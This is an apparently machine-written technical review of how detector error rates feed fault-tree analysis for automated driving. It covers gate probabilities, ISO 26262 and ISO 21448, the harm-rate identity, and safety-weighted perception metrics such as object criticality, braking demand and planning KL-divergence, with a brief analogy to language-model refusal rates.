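# Safety-weighted error metrics and raw error rates as inputs to fault trees, from automated driving to language models

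## What a fault tree needs from an error rate

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system could cause a particular harm, and how often. The root of the tree is the top event, the harmful outcome under study, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. The analyst writes the events that could cause it underneath, then the causes of those events, and stops at the basic events, which the tree does not break down further. The tree shows only how the events are logically connected, so the numbers for the basic events have to come from repair records, bench tests or field data. The result for the top event is only as accurate as those numbers.

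Engineers first used fault tree analysis in 1961, on a missile launch control system (Jahanian, 2025, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*). It has since become routine, and those that require it include the US aviation and nuclear regulators and the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023, *PFL*).

Typical basic events include a valve sticking or an operator pressing the wrong button. A machine-learning model is a less familiar kind of cause because it doesn't wear out and makes some mistakes even in normal operation. Its developers usually measure a raw error rate, which counts every mistake equally, on a test set of examples with known answers. This rate is easy to obtain, but it may not be the number a basic event needs, because most of the mistakes it counts may be unable to hurt anyone.

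### Gates, probabilities and rates

Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur; the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. In probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, P(B given A) is simply P(B), and the AND gate becomes a plain multiplication.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) contains a small illustrative fault tree in which a drone crashes into a person if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7) or if the drone is out of control, which results from a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). The tree has only OR gates, so if the three causes are independent, the probability of the crash is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88. Adding the three probabilities would give 1.4, which is not a valid probability. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002)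 note in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that the sum never understates the probability at an OR gate and is accurate for independent events with probabilities below about 0.1. At an AND gate, multiplying the probabilities can greatly understate the result if the events are dependent. For example, if B always accompanies A, the true probability is P(A), which can be far larger than P(A) × P(B).

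The numbers also have different units. Some basic events have a failure rate per hour of operation, while others have a probability of failure per demand, such as the probability that a relief valve fails to lift when it is needed. For a component with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failure within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when that product is small. A probability per demand cannot be converted this way. Jahanian, for example, enters a frequency of zero for a logic controller with a fixed failure probability of 0.00056, because a fixed probability cannot be written as a frequency. Analysts often use fixed probabilities for enabling conditions, which are the circumstances under which another event can lead to the top event.

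An AND gate can combine rates and probabilities, but two hourly rates cannot simply be multiplied, because the result would be in units of "per hour squared". If one input has a frequency w and the others have fixed probabilities p₁ and p₂, Jahanian's general formula reduces to w × p₁ × p₂, which is also a frequency.

A test-set error rate is a probability per demand, where each image or each object to be found is one demand. To convert it to collisions per hour, an analyst also needs to know how often demands arise and what happens after a mistake. Stamatelatos and colleagues give two rules for component data that apply here unchanged: the figure should fit the component's actual use and operating environment, and it should measure the same failure mode as the one in the tree. A rate of missing any object, for example, does not measure how often the system misses a pedestrian in the car's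 path.

### From a missed object to a collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, divide automated driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera, radar or lidar data into a list of objects with positions. Prediction estimates where those objects may go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control operates the brakes and steering. Only perception has a ground truth to compare its output with, since a prediction or a plan can only be more or less adequate. This is one reason clear error rates exist for perception but are scarce for the later stages, which are closer to the harm.

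A misdetection is either a false negative, where the detector misses a real object, or a false positive, where it reports an object that does not exist. A false negative can cause the car to brake late or not at all and hit what is ahead. False positives can also injure people, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be struck from behind.

A perception error does not always cause harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that braking harder a moment later can make up for a single missed frame, but a miss that persists as the car approaches an obstacle may become impossible to correct. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that a misdetection may be hazardous close to the vehicle but benign far away. Researchers have tried to capture such differences with criticality metrics, which score danger from distance, speed and path, and with planner-centric metrics,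 which score an error by how much it changes the planner's output.

The standard measures of a detector, recall and precision, don't account for how dangerous an error is. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so one minus recall is the miss rate. Precision is the share of its reports that correspond to a real object. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects, and the detector finds 900 of them and also reports 100 that are not there. Recall and precision are then both 90%. Missing a parked van 150 metres away lowers recall by the same amount as missing a child on the crossing.

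Using precision in a fault tree requires extra care. One minus precision is the fraction of reports that are false, so it must be multiplied by the number of reports per hour to give an hourly rate of false reports. That number depends on how readily the detector reports things.

Mean average precision is even less suitable as an input to a fault tree, because it is not the probability of any event that occurs on the road. Detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and moving the cut-off score trades precision against recall. Average precision summarises that trade-off over all cut-offs for one class of object. Mean average precision averages the results across classes and, in some benchmarks, also across stricter and looser rules for how well a reported box must overlap the true one. This makes it useful for ranking detectors, but a vehicle on the road runs its detector with particular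 settings.

For language models, the corresponding raw measures are the refusal rate (the share of requests a model declines) and the compliance rate (the share it answers). Both weight every request equally, regardless of what a person could do with the answer.

### Harm with and without a malfunction

ISO 26262 is one of two international standards that together cover the safety of road vehicle electronics. It deals with malfunctions, where hardware or software departs from its specification. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe the standard's rating scheme in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity has four classes. S0 means no injuries, and S1 means moderate injuries at worst. S2 covers serious injuries, including life-threatening ones that the victim will probably survive. S3 covers injuries where survival is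 uncertain.

Analysts combine severity with exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could do harm) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm). They assign an integrity level from A to D, or QM (quality management) for the lowest risks.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) describes its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits of performance. The scope statement in SIS's *Vägfordon* (2022), the Swedish edition, excludes faults that the ISO 26262 series already covers. A perception error usually falls under ISO 21448. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk is still running exactly as its developers built it.

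The difference can decide whether anyone examines an error. Abbaspour and colleagues analyze a driver-assistance function that allows hands-off driving when perception judges the road suitable. If perception wrongly judges a road suitable, a false positive, it can lead drivers to let go of the wheel when they shouldn't. Under ISO 26262, the function was rated QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The parallel analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard of severity S2 that required an assessment of the remaining risk.

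Neither label supplies a number for a basic event. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) go through ISO 21448 clause by clause and find that purely qualitative judgements can meet all its core requirements on evaluating risk. Once a manufacturer adopts a numerical limit on harm, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour, it also needs a figure for every step between the detector and the injury.

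### The harm-rate identity

Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, have tended to skip these steps. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from an earlier template for autonomous systems. The first is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The second is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no calculation that derives the first claim from the second.

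An annex to ISO 21448 gives a partial formula for the acceptable rate of a harm. It multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous scenario, that nobody brings the situation under control, and that the harm is severe. Putze and colleagues object that each probability should be conditional on everything earlier in the chain, and that one product covers only one route to the harm when there are usually several. Their corrected version adds up the products for all known combinations of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. If combinations can overlap, the sum is an upper bound.

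Salay and colleagues arrive at the same structure from the perception side. Stripped of their notation, and counted per hour, it is the identity on which any use of an error rate in a fault tree rests:

harm rate = sum over situations of (frequency of the situation) × (probability of an error in it) × (probability of harm given that error there)

In a fault tree, this is an OR gate over situations, with an AND gate under each. The first factor is a rate per hour, and the other two are probabilities per demand. The factors within a branch need not be independent, because each is conditional on the ones before it. The situations should not overlap, and any the analyst has not listed need a branch of their own. For that branch, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. This assumes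 that automated cars will crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, which is far from certain.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the factors can be estimated separately. Salay and colleagues hold that replacing the detector should not, in practice, change how often situations occur, unless the driving policy takes account of the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads. Putze and colleagues argue that all the probabilities depend on the system. For example, a car that drives more on motorways will be behind lorries more often, and so will be exposed more often to objects falling off them. The two positions are compatible if the first applies only to changes of detector. A new route planner or driving policy would require new estimates.

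The raw error rate is a sum over situations of the error probability in each situation times that situation's share of the test set. If an analyst skips the identity and enters this rate, multiplied by the total number of objects per hour, as the basic event, the calculation sets the probability of harm given an error to 1 in every situation. It also replaces the mix of situations on the road with the mix in the test set. Neither substitution is visible in the finished diagram.

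The first substitution can only overstate the harm from the errors counted. Salay and colleagues allow it as a conservative choice where the resulting bound is still low enough, but they first restrict the count to error patterns they have already identified as hazardous. With a raw rate, the bound is seldom low enough. Putze and colleagues cite the civil aviation limit for catastrophic failures, which is fewer than one per billion hours. If every miss counted as a catastrophic failure, a car that met 1,000 objects an hour would have to miss fewer than one in a trillion to stay within that limit.

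The second substitution can make a detector look worse than it will be in ordinary use if the test set contains a lot of fog and darkness, or make it look better if the test set was recorded on clear afternoons. Salay and colleagues propose measuring the error rate separately under each condition and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs in the area of operation, using weather records for rain or sales figures for vehicle colours.

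In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 objects an hour and its detector misses 10% of them, so it misses 100 an hour. If one miss in 10,000 leads to a collision, the collision rate is 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 an hour, or one collision in 100 hours of driving. An analyst who entered every miss in the fault tree as a collision would predict 100 collisions an hour.

Always dividing the result by 10,000 would not fix the method. Suppose 900 of the objects are distant and 100 are near, that missing a distant object never causes a collision, and that missing a near one causes a collision one time in 100. Detector A is the one just described, and detector B is its proposed replacement.

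| Invented figures | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant objects missed per hour, of 900 | 99 | 50 |
| Near objects missed per hour, of 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw miss rate | 10% | 5.2% |
| Collisions per hour | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Detector B has about half detector A's raw miss rate but twice its collision rate. The figure of one collision per 10,000 misses was an average over detector A's errors, so it does not apply to a detector that makes different errors.

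The mix of objects in the test set matters just as much. If half are near and half distant, detector A misses 6% of them, although it is unchanged. At 1,000 objects an hour and one collision per 10,000 misses, that 6% gives 0.006 collisions an hour, but the true rate is 0.01.

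## Sorting misdetections by distance, motion and braking demand

The hardest factor to estimate in the harm-rate identity is the probability of harm given an error. An analyst could estimate it by running the whole vehicle with the error, but a team that is still developing a detector may have no planner to run. The team usually does have recorded drives in which people have labelled the position, size and speed of every object. From these labels, it can work out where a missed object was, where it was heading and how hard the car would have had to brake for it. Several groups have built criticality metrics from this information alone.

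### Drawing a line around the car

The simplest approach is to draw a boundary around the vehicle. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) defines a "critical area" near the vehicle in which the detector must not miss any object. The paper tolerates misses outside that area because they pose no immediate danger. It treats false positives as a performance issue even inside the area, which ignores the risk of rear-end collisions.

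Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, derive the boundary from the braking distance. They assume a car travelling at 30 km/h, a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a processing delay of 0.4 seconds. The car travels about 4 m during the delay and 12 m while braking, and fixed allowances add 6 m, which makes 22 m in total. In the validation images of CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, they found 348 clearly visible pedestrians nearer than this and 1,269 further away. They conclude that the benchmark's usual score mostly reflects distant pedestrians.

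They also trained 44 detectors, 11 from each of four designs. FPN-ResNet-50 had the worst average miss rate on the usual score, at 11.6%. For nearby pedestrians only, it came second, at 4.5%, although its confidence interval overlaps those of the designs ranked first and third. The team sorted false positives as well. A second box around a real pedestrian, or a box of the wrong size, is less disruptive than a "ghost detection" unrelated to any pedestrian.

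A boundary drawn for one speed doesn't work at another, since the same formula gives a distance of 61 m at 60 km/h. The boundary also ignores direction, although a car 15 m away may be approaching or driving off. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, therefore used the time to collision, allowing for uncertainty about how others will move. Their method found significantly different numbers of critical scenarios for two networks with comparable detection performance.

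### The object criticality model

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, replace the boundary with a weight between 0 and 1 for each object. They start from three quantities: the object's current distance d, the closest distance r at which it will pass if it and the car both keep their present velocities, and the time t until it reaches that closest point. Each gives a score that falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity approaches a chosen maximum:

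κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D_max)²)

The scores κ_r and κ_t have the same form, with maxima R_max and T_max. The object's weight combines all three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Readers may recognise the formula for an OR gate with three independent inputs. Ceccarelli and Montecchi did borrow it from reliability analysis, but they state that the scores are not probabilities. A weight of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a collision, so it cannot serve as a basic event. (*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), which reuses the model, describes the combination as linear, but the original formula is a product.)

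One example uses maxima of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds. The PGD detector missed a car very close to the vehicle, weighted 0.98, and another nearby car in a slightly less dangerous position, weighted 0.89. A third missed car, within 30 m but heading elsewhere, had a weight of 0.60. Missed cars beyond 30 m that were not on a collision course had a weight of zero. Because the formula works like an OR gate, closeness alone is enough to give a substantial weight, so a car 19 m away and driving off still scores 0.60.

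The weights then replace the plain counts in recall and precision:

safety-weighted recall = predicted weight of the objects found / true weight of all real objects

reliability-weighted precision = true weight of the objects found / predicted weight of everything reported

The predicted weights come from the positions and speeds that the detector reports, and the true weights come from the labels. Both measures have a maximum of 1. Reliability here means uninterrupted driving, so phantom objects lower precision in proportion to how threatening they appear.

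Suppose a scene contains one object with a weight of 0.9 and nine with a weight of 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. A detector that misses only the dangerous object has an ordinary recall of 90%, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.9 / 1.8 = 50%. If it misses one of the harmless objects instead, ordinary recall is still 90% and safety-weighted recall is 94%.

These results assume that the detector reports positions and speeds correctly. If it misses the dangerous object and overstates the danger of the other nine, giving each a predicted weight of 0.2, the safety-weighted recall is 1.8 / 1.8, a perfect score. The example is extreme, but it shows that errors in position and speed can hide a serious miss.

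Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on cars in the validation set of nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes with labelled objects. They computed an average precision from the weighted measures for 1,500 combinations of the three maxima. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car's centre, 567 of the combinations ranked the detectors differently from ordinary average precision. The number rose to 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 m.

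These counts make the effect look larger than it is, because the weighting changed the order of detectors that were already almost level. In the paper's four detailed examples, which come from the settings with the largest changes in ranking, REG1.6 had the highest ordinary score but lost first place to SSNREG after weighting. At a tolerance of 1 m, REG1.6 and SSNREG had ordinary scores of 0.837 and 0.835, and weighted scores of 0.877 and 0.881. PGD and the other camera-only detector stayed in the bottom two places in all four examples.

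*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports larger shifts with a different safety score, which penalizes boxes only lightly for being too big or too near. PGD and the camera-lidar detector BEVFusion perform well on standard metrics but worse on this score.

The weighted score depends on the maxima as much as on the detector. A short D_max excludes the distant cars that are hardest to detect, so the weighted score is generally higher than the ordinary one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise choosing the maxima based on the application's requirements, and do not claim that a high score shows that a detector is safe.

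### Letting the worst miss decide

An average over many objects can hide one fatal miss. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) proposes a metric in which one such miss can reduce a frame's score to zero. The metric starts from ordinary measures of detection and tracking quality, then predicts where each object will be during the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. If a missed object would come closer than a safe distance, the metric estimates the impact speed and multiplies the frame's score by a factor for the likely injury: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. If a frame contains several such misses, the worst one sets the factor. Another factor lowers the score when the system takes too long to detect an object.

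The safe distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for how automated cars should behave. When one car follows another, the safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision if the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes gently.

In a scene from KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, Volk and colleagues raised the vehicles' speeds so that a collision would occur. The detector found five of the nine objects and reported no false positives, so precision was 100% and recall was 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, and the safety score was 0.

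The metric also reversed the ranking of two real detectors on KITTI recordings. Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 versus 0.51) but a lower safety score (0.46 versus 0.48). On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, found only 14% of the objects but still had a safety score of 0.79. Volk and colleagues explain that the scene had only two objects, one of them so far away that missing it made no difference to safety.

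The multipliers are a problem for a fault tree. The factor of zero marks a miss that could have been fatal, but it includes no estimate of how often such a miss would cause a death. The intermediate values come from dividing the range between 0 and 1 into steps.

### Testing the metrics on crashes

Any metric of this kind can fail by classifying a dangerous object as irrelevant. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, checked how often this happens in 159 crash scenarios (4,995 frames) from the DeepAccident dataset. In every scenario, the test vehicle collides with one other vehicle. They applied each metric to the labelled positions and speeds, rather than to a detector's output, and recorded whether it flagged the other vehicle as critical before the crash.

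| Metric and threshold | Scenarios with at least one flag | Frames flagged | Mean time from first flag to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, 1 s | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 s |
| Time to collision, 4 s | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.6 s |
| RSS distances, no drift margin | 81.4% | 16.7% | 1.7 s |
| RSS distances, applied from both vehicles | 97.7% | 35.9% | 2.4 s |
| Time to brake, 1 s | 100% | 74.9% | 5.7 s |
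| Time to accident, 1.5 s | 100% | 97.6% | 5.7 s |
| SACRED | 100% | 97.9% | 5.7 s |

SACRED is a set of minimum distances for motorway driving, based on German traffic rules. The drift margin is an extra sideways gap in the RSS rules, and widening it to 1 m raised the share of flagged scenarios from 81.4% to 89.5%.

The RSS result matters for the metric of Volk and colleagues, which uses RSS distances to decide which misses are relevant to safety. If RSS never flags the vehicle in a crash, a metric based on it may treat the failure to see that vehicle as irrelevant. Time to collision has a different weakness. When two cars drive a few metres apart at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, yet the car behind still needs to see the one in front.

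Gamerdinger and colleagues improved the results by applying a metric from both vehicles' points of view and counting the object as critical if either direction flagged it. Combining different metrics in the same way also helped. Time to accident and SACRED together flagged the other vehicle in every frame.

That perfect result is weak evidence that the metric can sort errors, because the test covers only vehicles that did crash. A rule that flagged every object on the road would also score 100%, but it couldn't separate harmful misses from harmless ones. Time to accident may be close to such a rule. The paper's formula uses the test vehicle's speed and a mean speed, but not the other vehicle's position. With both speeds at 10 m/s, it gives about 1.0 second, which is under the 1.5-second threshold whether the other vehicle is 5 m or 500 m away. To show that a metric can sort errors, the test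 would also have to count how often the metric flags vehicles that posed no danger.

In *EPSM*, the same group (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) propose a metric based on these findings to replace the one by Volk and colleagues. It drops the RSS distances and bases criticality on the time to collision, the time and distance of the closest encounter, and a check for vehicles approaching from behind. Severity comes from statistical models fitted to real accidents, and the model for pedestrians uses the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. The weight of a missed object is criticality times severity, and the formula multiplies the worst miss by 16 and the next worst by 4, so that many good detections cannot cancel out a dangerous miss. EPSM also scores lane detection, since a car that misjudges its lane may steer towards an object it has missed.

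In one scenario, a vehicle approaches an intersection from the left and the detector misses it. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The detections come from a statistical sensor model that the researchers could adjust, so the example shows how the metric behaves but is weak evidence of how often real detectors fail in this way. Across all the crash scenarios, recall averaged 95% and the object safety score averaged 0.70.

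Volk and colleagues label a score between 0.4 and 0.6 on their metric "good, low probability of minor injuries", while EPSM labels the same range "bad, low probability of minor injuries". The labels are a convention, and neither group measured injury rates for the scores.

### Braking demand and lost speed

A score with a physical unit is easier to check. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures missed objects by the braking they would require and false detections by the speed they would make the vehicle lose. These metrics need only the recording and the detector's output, whereas planning KL-divergence needs a planner, whose output it compares with and without the error.

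The method first matches reports to real objects in each frame and links the errors for one object into a track. A gate then checks whether the object and the car could collide within five seconds. It draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and enlarges it to cover ordinary acceleration, braking and swerving. If the two ellipses overlap at any point, the error passes the gate and receives a score.

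For a missed object, the score is the maximum deceleration rate (MDR), the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. The formula is simplest for a stationary object straight ahead. If the car drives at speed v and its brakes respond after t seconds, it covers a distance of vt before it starts to slow. From an initial distance R, that leaves R − vt for braking. A car braking at a constant rate a needs v² / (2a) to stop, so the required rate is:

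a = v² / (2(R − vt))

Kaul and colleagues use a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking. With that delay, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) must decelerate at 100 / (2 × 7) ≈ 7.1 m/s² to avoid hitting a stationary car 10 m ahead, which is emergency braking. If the stationary car is 50 m ahead, the vehicle needs only 100 / (2 × 47) ≈ 1.1 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice, yet missing either car lowers recall by the same amount.

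Speed matters as much as distance. At 20 m/s, the car 50 m away requires braking at about 4.5 m/s². For moving objects, the calculation uses the closing speed and allows for the other vehicle's acceleration or braking.

The paper sorts missed tracks into four classes by MDR: safe below 2 m/s², moderate from 2 to 4, critical from 4 to 6 and imminent above 6. The scale stops at 10 m/s², roughly the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

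Phantoms need a different measure because a car can brake gently for something that isn't there and still lose a lot of speed. False speed reduction (FSR) is the average braking rate the phantom would require, multiplied by how long it lasts. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), above the 2.5 m/s threshold for the critical class.

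FSR does not predict how much speed the car would lose. The detector runs on a recording, so the car never slows down for the phantom and the braking demand keeps adding up. The largest value in the nuScenes results is 200 m/s (720 km/h).

A third measure, lateral evasion acceleration, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. It can differ greatly from the braking demand. In one scene, a detector missed the car directly in front for 38 frames, and the MDR reached the 10 m/s² limit, but a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the car. The calculation doesn't account for whether an adjacent lane is free.

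Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three perception pipelines on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. For phantom cars on nuScenes, the weighting changed the ranking. The pipeline built on the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom tracks than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its tracks lasted longer and their total FSR was about 50% higher. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had the higher total.

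On both datasets, and for both cars and trucks, the three pipelines rank in the same order by total MDR as by number of missed tracks. The average MDR per missed track hardly varies between pipelines, so the total mostly reflects the count. A raw miss rate can rank detectors wrongly, as in the invented example of detectors A and B, but it did not do so for these three pipelines.

### How many misdetections are harmless

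Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their chosen criticality thresholds. If an analyst treats such errors as harmless and scales down a raw error rate accordingly, the size of the reduction depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

The gate makes the largest difference. In the enlarged ellipses, each vehicle's possible sideways reach grows with the square of time, to about 26 m after five seconds. Two vehicles driving level with each other can therefore be 50 m apart and still pass the gate. On nuScenes, about 98% of missed tracks passed this loose gate. Since MDR uses only the distance along the car's direction of travel, an oncoming car on the far side of the road can receive the maximum score once it passes the gate.

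Kaul and colleagues also tried a tight gate, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and tests whether the two outlines overlap. Only about 2% of missed tracks passed this gate.

| Missed tracks on nuScenes, three pipelines together | Critical or imminent | Share of missed tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Loose gate, cars and trucks | 2,946 of 12,656 | 23% |
| Loose gate, cars on the vehicle's path only | about 240 of 10,671 | about 2% |
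| Tight gate, cars and trucks | 47 of 12,656 | 0.4% |

The middle row follows from a separate finding in the paper. About 90% of the missed car tracks that were critical under the loose gate were off the vehicle's path, meaning they never came within 1.75 m of its centre line. Their median sideways distance was more than 20 m.

The top and bottom rows cover the same detectors, recordings and misses, but their counts of dangerous misses differ by a factor of about 60. An analyst who used these counts to set the rate of a basic event in a fault tree would get rates that differ by the same factor.

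The tight gate gives the smaller number, but it can discard misses that matter. Suppose the system misses a car that is driving alongside in the next lane and changes lanes two seconds later. The tight gate extends the car's present motion in a straight line, finds no overlap and discards the track. The loose gate keeps the track, but it also keeps thousands of vehicles that could never have reached the automated car. Neither gate uses a map, so neither can distinguish a neighbouring lane from the far side of a crash barrier.

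The choice of gate also affects how much MDR adds to older metrics. Of 3,237 missed tracks with an MDR above 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision of more than four seconds, so the usual thresholds would not have flagged them. Kaul and colleagues present this as evidence that MDR can be used to identify dangers that other metrics don't capture, but some of these tracks are probably vehicles well off the path. Under the tight gate, the correlation between MDR and an established measure of required braking rises from 0.30 to 0.68.

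The thresholds also depend on road friction. Setting the threshold for a critical miss at 4 m/s² assumes that the car can brake much harder than that. With the friction coefficient of 0.3 that Feifel and colleagues use, a car can brake at no more than about 2.9 m/s². On such a road, some misses that Kaul and colleagues class as moderate would end in a collision unless the car could steer away.

The share of phantoms above the threshold varies with the dataset. About 13% of AB3DMOT's phantom car tracks were critical on nuScenes, compared with 0.6% on Argoverse 2. Kaul and colleagues attribute the lower average FSR on Argoverse 2 partly to different scenes and partly to its labels, which come ten times a second instead of twice and so reveal many more short-lived phantoms. The figures for misses contain an unexplained discrepancy. According to the paper's text, 70% to 84% of missed tracks on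 nuScenes were in the safe class, but in its table at least 21% reached the critical threshold for every pipeline and type of vehicle, so at most 79% could have been safe.

A score may also be low partly because of how the driver of the recorded car responded. On Argoverse 2, BEVFusion failed to detect a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The MDR was only 2.4 m/s², well below the critical threshold, because both vehicles slowed down and stopped. But the recorded car was not relying on BEVFusion. A car that relied on it alone to detect the vehicle might have kept going, and the braking demand would then have climbed as the gap closed.

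Some errors, however, look worse than they are. The matching rule allows up to 2 m between the reported and real centres of an object. If a report is 2.1 m off, the object counts as missed and can receive a high MDR, even though a planner might cope with the slightly wrong position. The unmatched report also counts as a phantom. All three pipelines ran at a single confidence cut-off, and a different one would change the number of both misses and phantoms.

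Kaul and colleagues conclude that their scores are suitable for screening errors and finding failures to study, but not for safety certification. They recommend adding map information to the gate and checking the flagged cases by hand or in closed-loop tests. An analyst could use the metrics to choose which of the 12,656 missed tracks to replay in a simulator first. The analyst would also need to replay some low-scoring tracks, because these can include a vehicle missed for 16 seconds.

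## Weighting misdetections by their effect on the planner

A score based on braking demand assumes that the car brakes in response to an object. A real planner might change lanes instead, or have been about to stop anyway. A team that has a planner can run it twice, once on the real objects and once on the objects its detector reported, and compare the two plans. The team can then give a miss little or no weight if it leaves the plan unchanged, without having to choose a boundary in metres.

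### Planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this idea into a metric called planning KL-divergence (PKL). They first trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive. The network takes a map and the outlines of the surrounding objects over the past two seconds, seen from above. For each quarter of a second up to four seconds ahead, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 0.3 m-wide square of a grid extending from 17 m behind the car to 60 m in front. The network learned from about 1.2 million car trajectories in nuScenes, so it imitates human drivers.

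To score a detector, an analyst runs the network on the labelled objects, which gives a distribution P for each future moment, and then on the detector's output, which gives a distribution Q. PKL adds up the differences:

PKL = sum over future moments of D(P ‖ Q)

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over grid squares of P × log(P / Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of 0. It has no upper limit, because P / Q can be very large for a square that is likely given the real objects and almost impossible given the reported ones.

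PKL measures only how far a detection error moves the plan, so errors with very different consequences can get the same score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network chooses only between driving on and stopping. The road is clear, so it gives driving on a probability of 90%, but a phantom detection reduces this to 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. Now suppose that a pedestrian is standing in the road, so the correct probability of driving on is 10%, and the detector's miss raises it to 90%. The divergence is again 1.76, although the phantom makes the car stop unnecessarily and the miss may kill someone.

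The network also stands in for a real vehicle's planner. On drives kept out of the training data, the square it rated most likely was correct 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 m from the car's true position. Philion and colleagues claim only that the network's reactions reflect what matters in driving, not that it is a perfect planner. Their derivation assumes that other road users do not react to the car within the four seconds.

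### Removing objects and asking people

To check those reactions, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the labels of each scene, choosing them by distance so that the number of misses stayed roughly constant while their distance from the car changed. PKL scores were worse when the missing vehicles were close. When they chose vehicles by speed instead, the scores were worse when the missing vehicles were fast. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mean average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed in either experiment.

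Removing objects one at a time showed that the most important object was not always the nearest. Phantoms had the largest effect on the path the car was most likely to take. MEGVII, a real detector, scored worst when a phantom directly ahead made a truck appear to be moving backwards, so the network predicted a stop. It scored best at a moment when it reported several people who did not exist, because the car was waiting at a traffic light and would have stayed there anyway.

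Philion and colleagues then showed online workers pairs of two-second animations of the same scene with different detection errors, and asked which errors were more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL.

This is evidence that PKL matches people's intuitions better than NDS does when the two conflict, but it does not show how often either metric correctly predicts collisions. The errors were synthetic, with one phantom object in every frame and a 5% chance of missing each real object. Some workers commented that the car had run into something, so they seem to have misunderstood the task.

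### Results for the nuScenes challenge

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues computed PKL for all the detectors submitted to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mean average precision was 0.93 across all the detectors, but only 0.47 among the competitive ones, those with a mean average precision above 0.45. Either metric can separate a good detector from a bad one, but the two may rank good detectors differently.

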